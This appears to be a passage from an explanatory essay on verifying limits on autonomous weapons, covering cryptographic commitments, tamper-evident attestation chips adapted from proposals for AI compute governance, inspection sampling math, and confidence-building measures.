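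Cryptography can help an army show that it set a weapon's limits before a mission, without revealing them at the time. Before the mission, the army could give the inspector a digital fingerprint of the settings, then reveal the settings a month later. If the fingerprint matches, the inspector knows that the army did not invent the limits afterwards. The army has to mix a long random number into the settings before making the fingerprint, because otherwise an enemy could work out where the weapon is allowed to operate by trying every plausible area until one matched. This procedure does not prove that the army loaded the limits into the weapon.

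### What tamper-evident hardware could add

Researchers have proposed hardware that would close part of this gap for AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small "guarantee processor" attached to a powerful AI chip. It would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. A secure enclosure would protect it, and the device would disable itself if it detected tampering.

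A weapon's veto could use a similar check, in four steps:

1. The inspector sends the weapon a new random number.
2. A protected chip makes a fingerprint of the veto's logic and settings.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

The random number prevents the army from replaying an old answer. If the army changes the settings, the fingerprint changes too, and the next check reveals it. But the army could change them just after a check and restore them before the next one, so the chip would also need a change counter that nobody can reset.

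Rivals would first have to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie consider existing commercial designs probably too weak, partly because manufacturers rush their products to market. They suggest that rival states design the protections together and justify each choice, so that nobody can add a hidden weakness. Alternatively, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. This might be acceptable for AI chips, because each processor would block any backdoor in the other. But few generals would agree to put an enemy's component in the path of a weapon's firing current.

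Production would need oversight too. They propose cameras and inspectors in the factories, tamper-evident packaging, and random assignment of finished devices so that nobody can choose a compromised batch. Inspectors would test about one device in 1,000 in great detail. If a share *p* of devices is tested and *n* are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

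If inspectors examined a random 0.1 per cent of the drones, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If an army altered only 100 drones, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, inspectors would have to examine about 3 per cent of all the drones, and imaging a chip in detail can destroy it.

Controls built into AI chips lose several of their advantages on a battlefield. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the most powerful chips, which work in large numbers in data centres where inspectors can find them. They accept that small amounts of computing power would remain outside the system. A drone needs only a small amount, so the chips that guide it could easily escape controls meant for data centres. Armies also use up cheap drones by the thousand and lose some to the enemy, who then has time to study the protections.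 A chip that disables itself after a knock may be tolerable in a data centre, where a technician can replace it, but not in a gun defending a ship.

The biggest difference between an AI chip and a weapon is that the AI chip does its work inside the device that inspectors have sealed, whereas the weapon does harm when current reaches a detonator outside the veto chip. The army could add another path for the current, and the veto's signature would still be valid. To rule that out, an inspector has to trace the wiring on the actual weapon, and the army must then seal the whole firing mechanism, not just the chip.

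Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, as an alternative to limits that inspectors can verify. Rival armies could, for example, demonstrate how their weapons behave when they lose a link, or publish the rules for changing a veto's settings. An opponent would still have to take much of this on trust.

Inspectors from the weapon's own government are in a much better position, because they can have security clearances and legal authority to enter a base. They could choose drones at random on the morning of a mission, open them, trace the wiring and check the settings against the approved ones. They could return without warning and read the count of changes. Their findings would be useful evidence to a foreign government only if it had reason to believe the inspectors were independent of the army they inspect.
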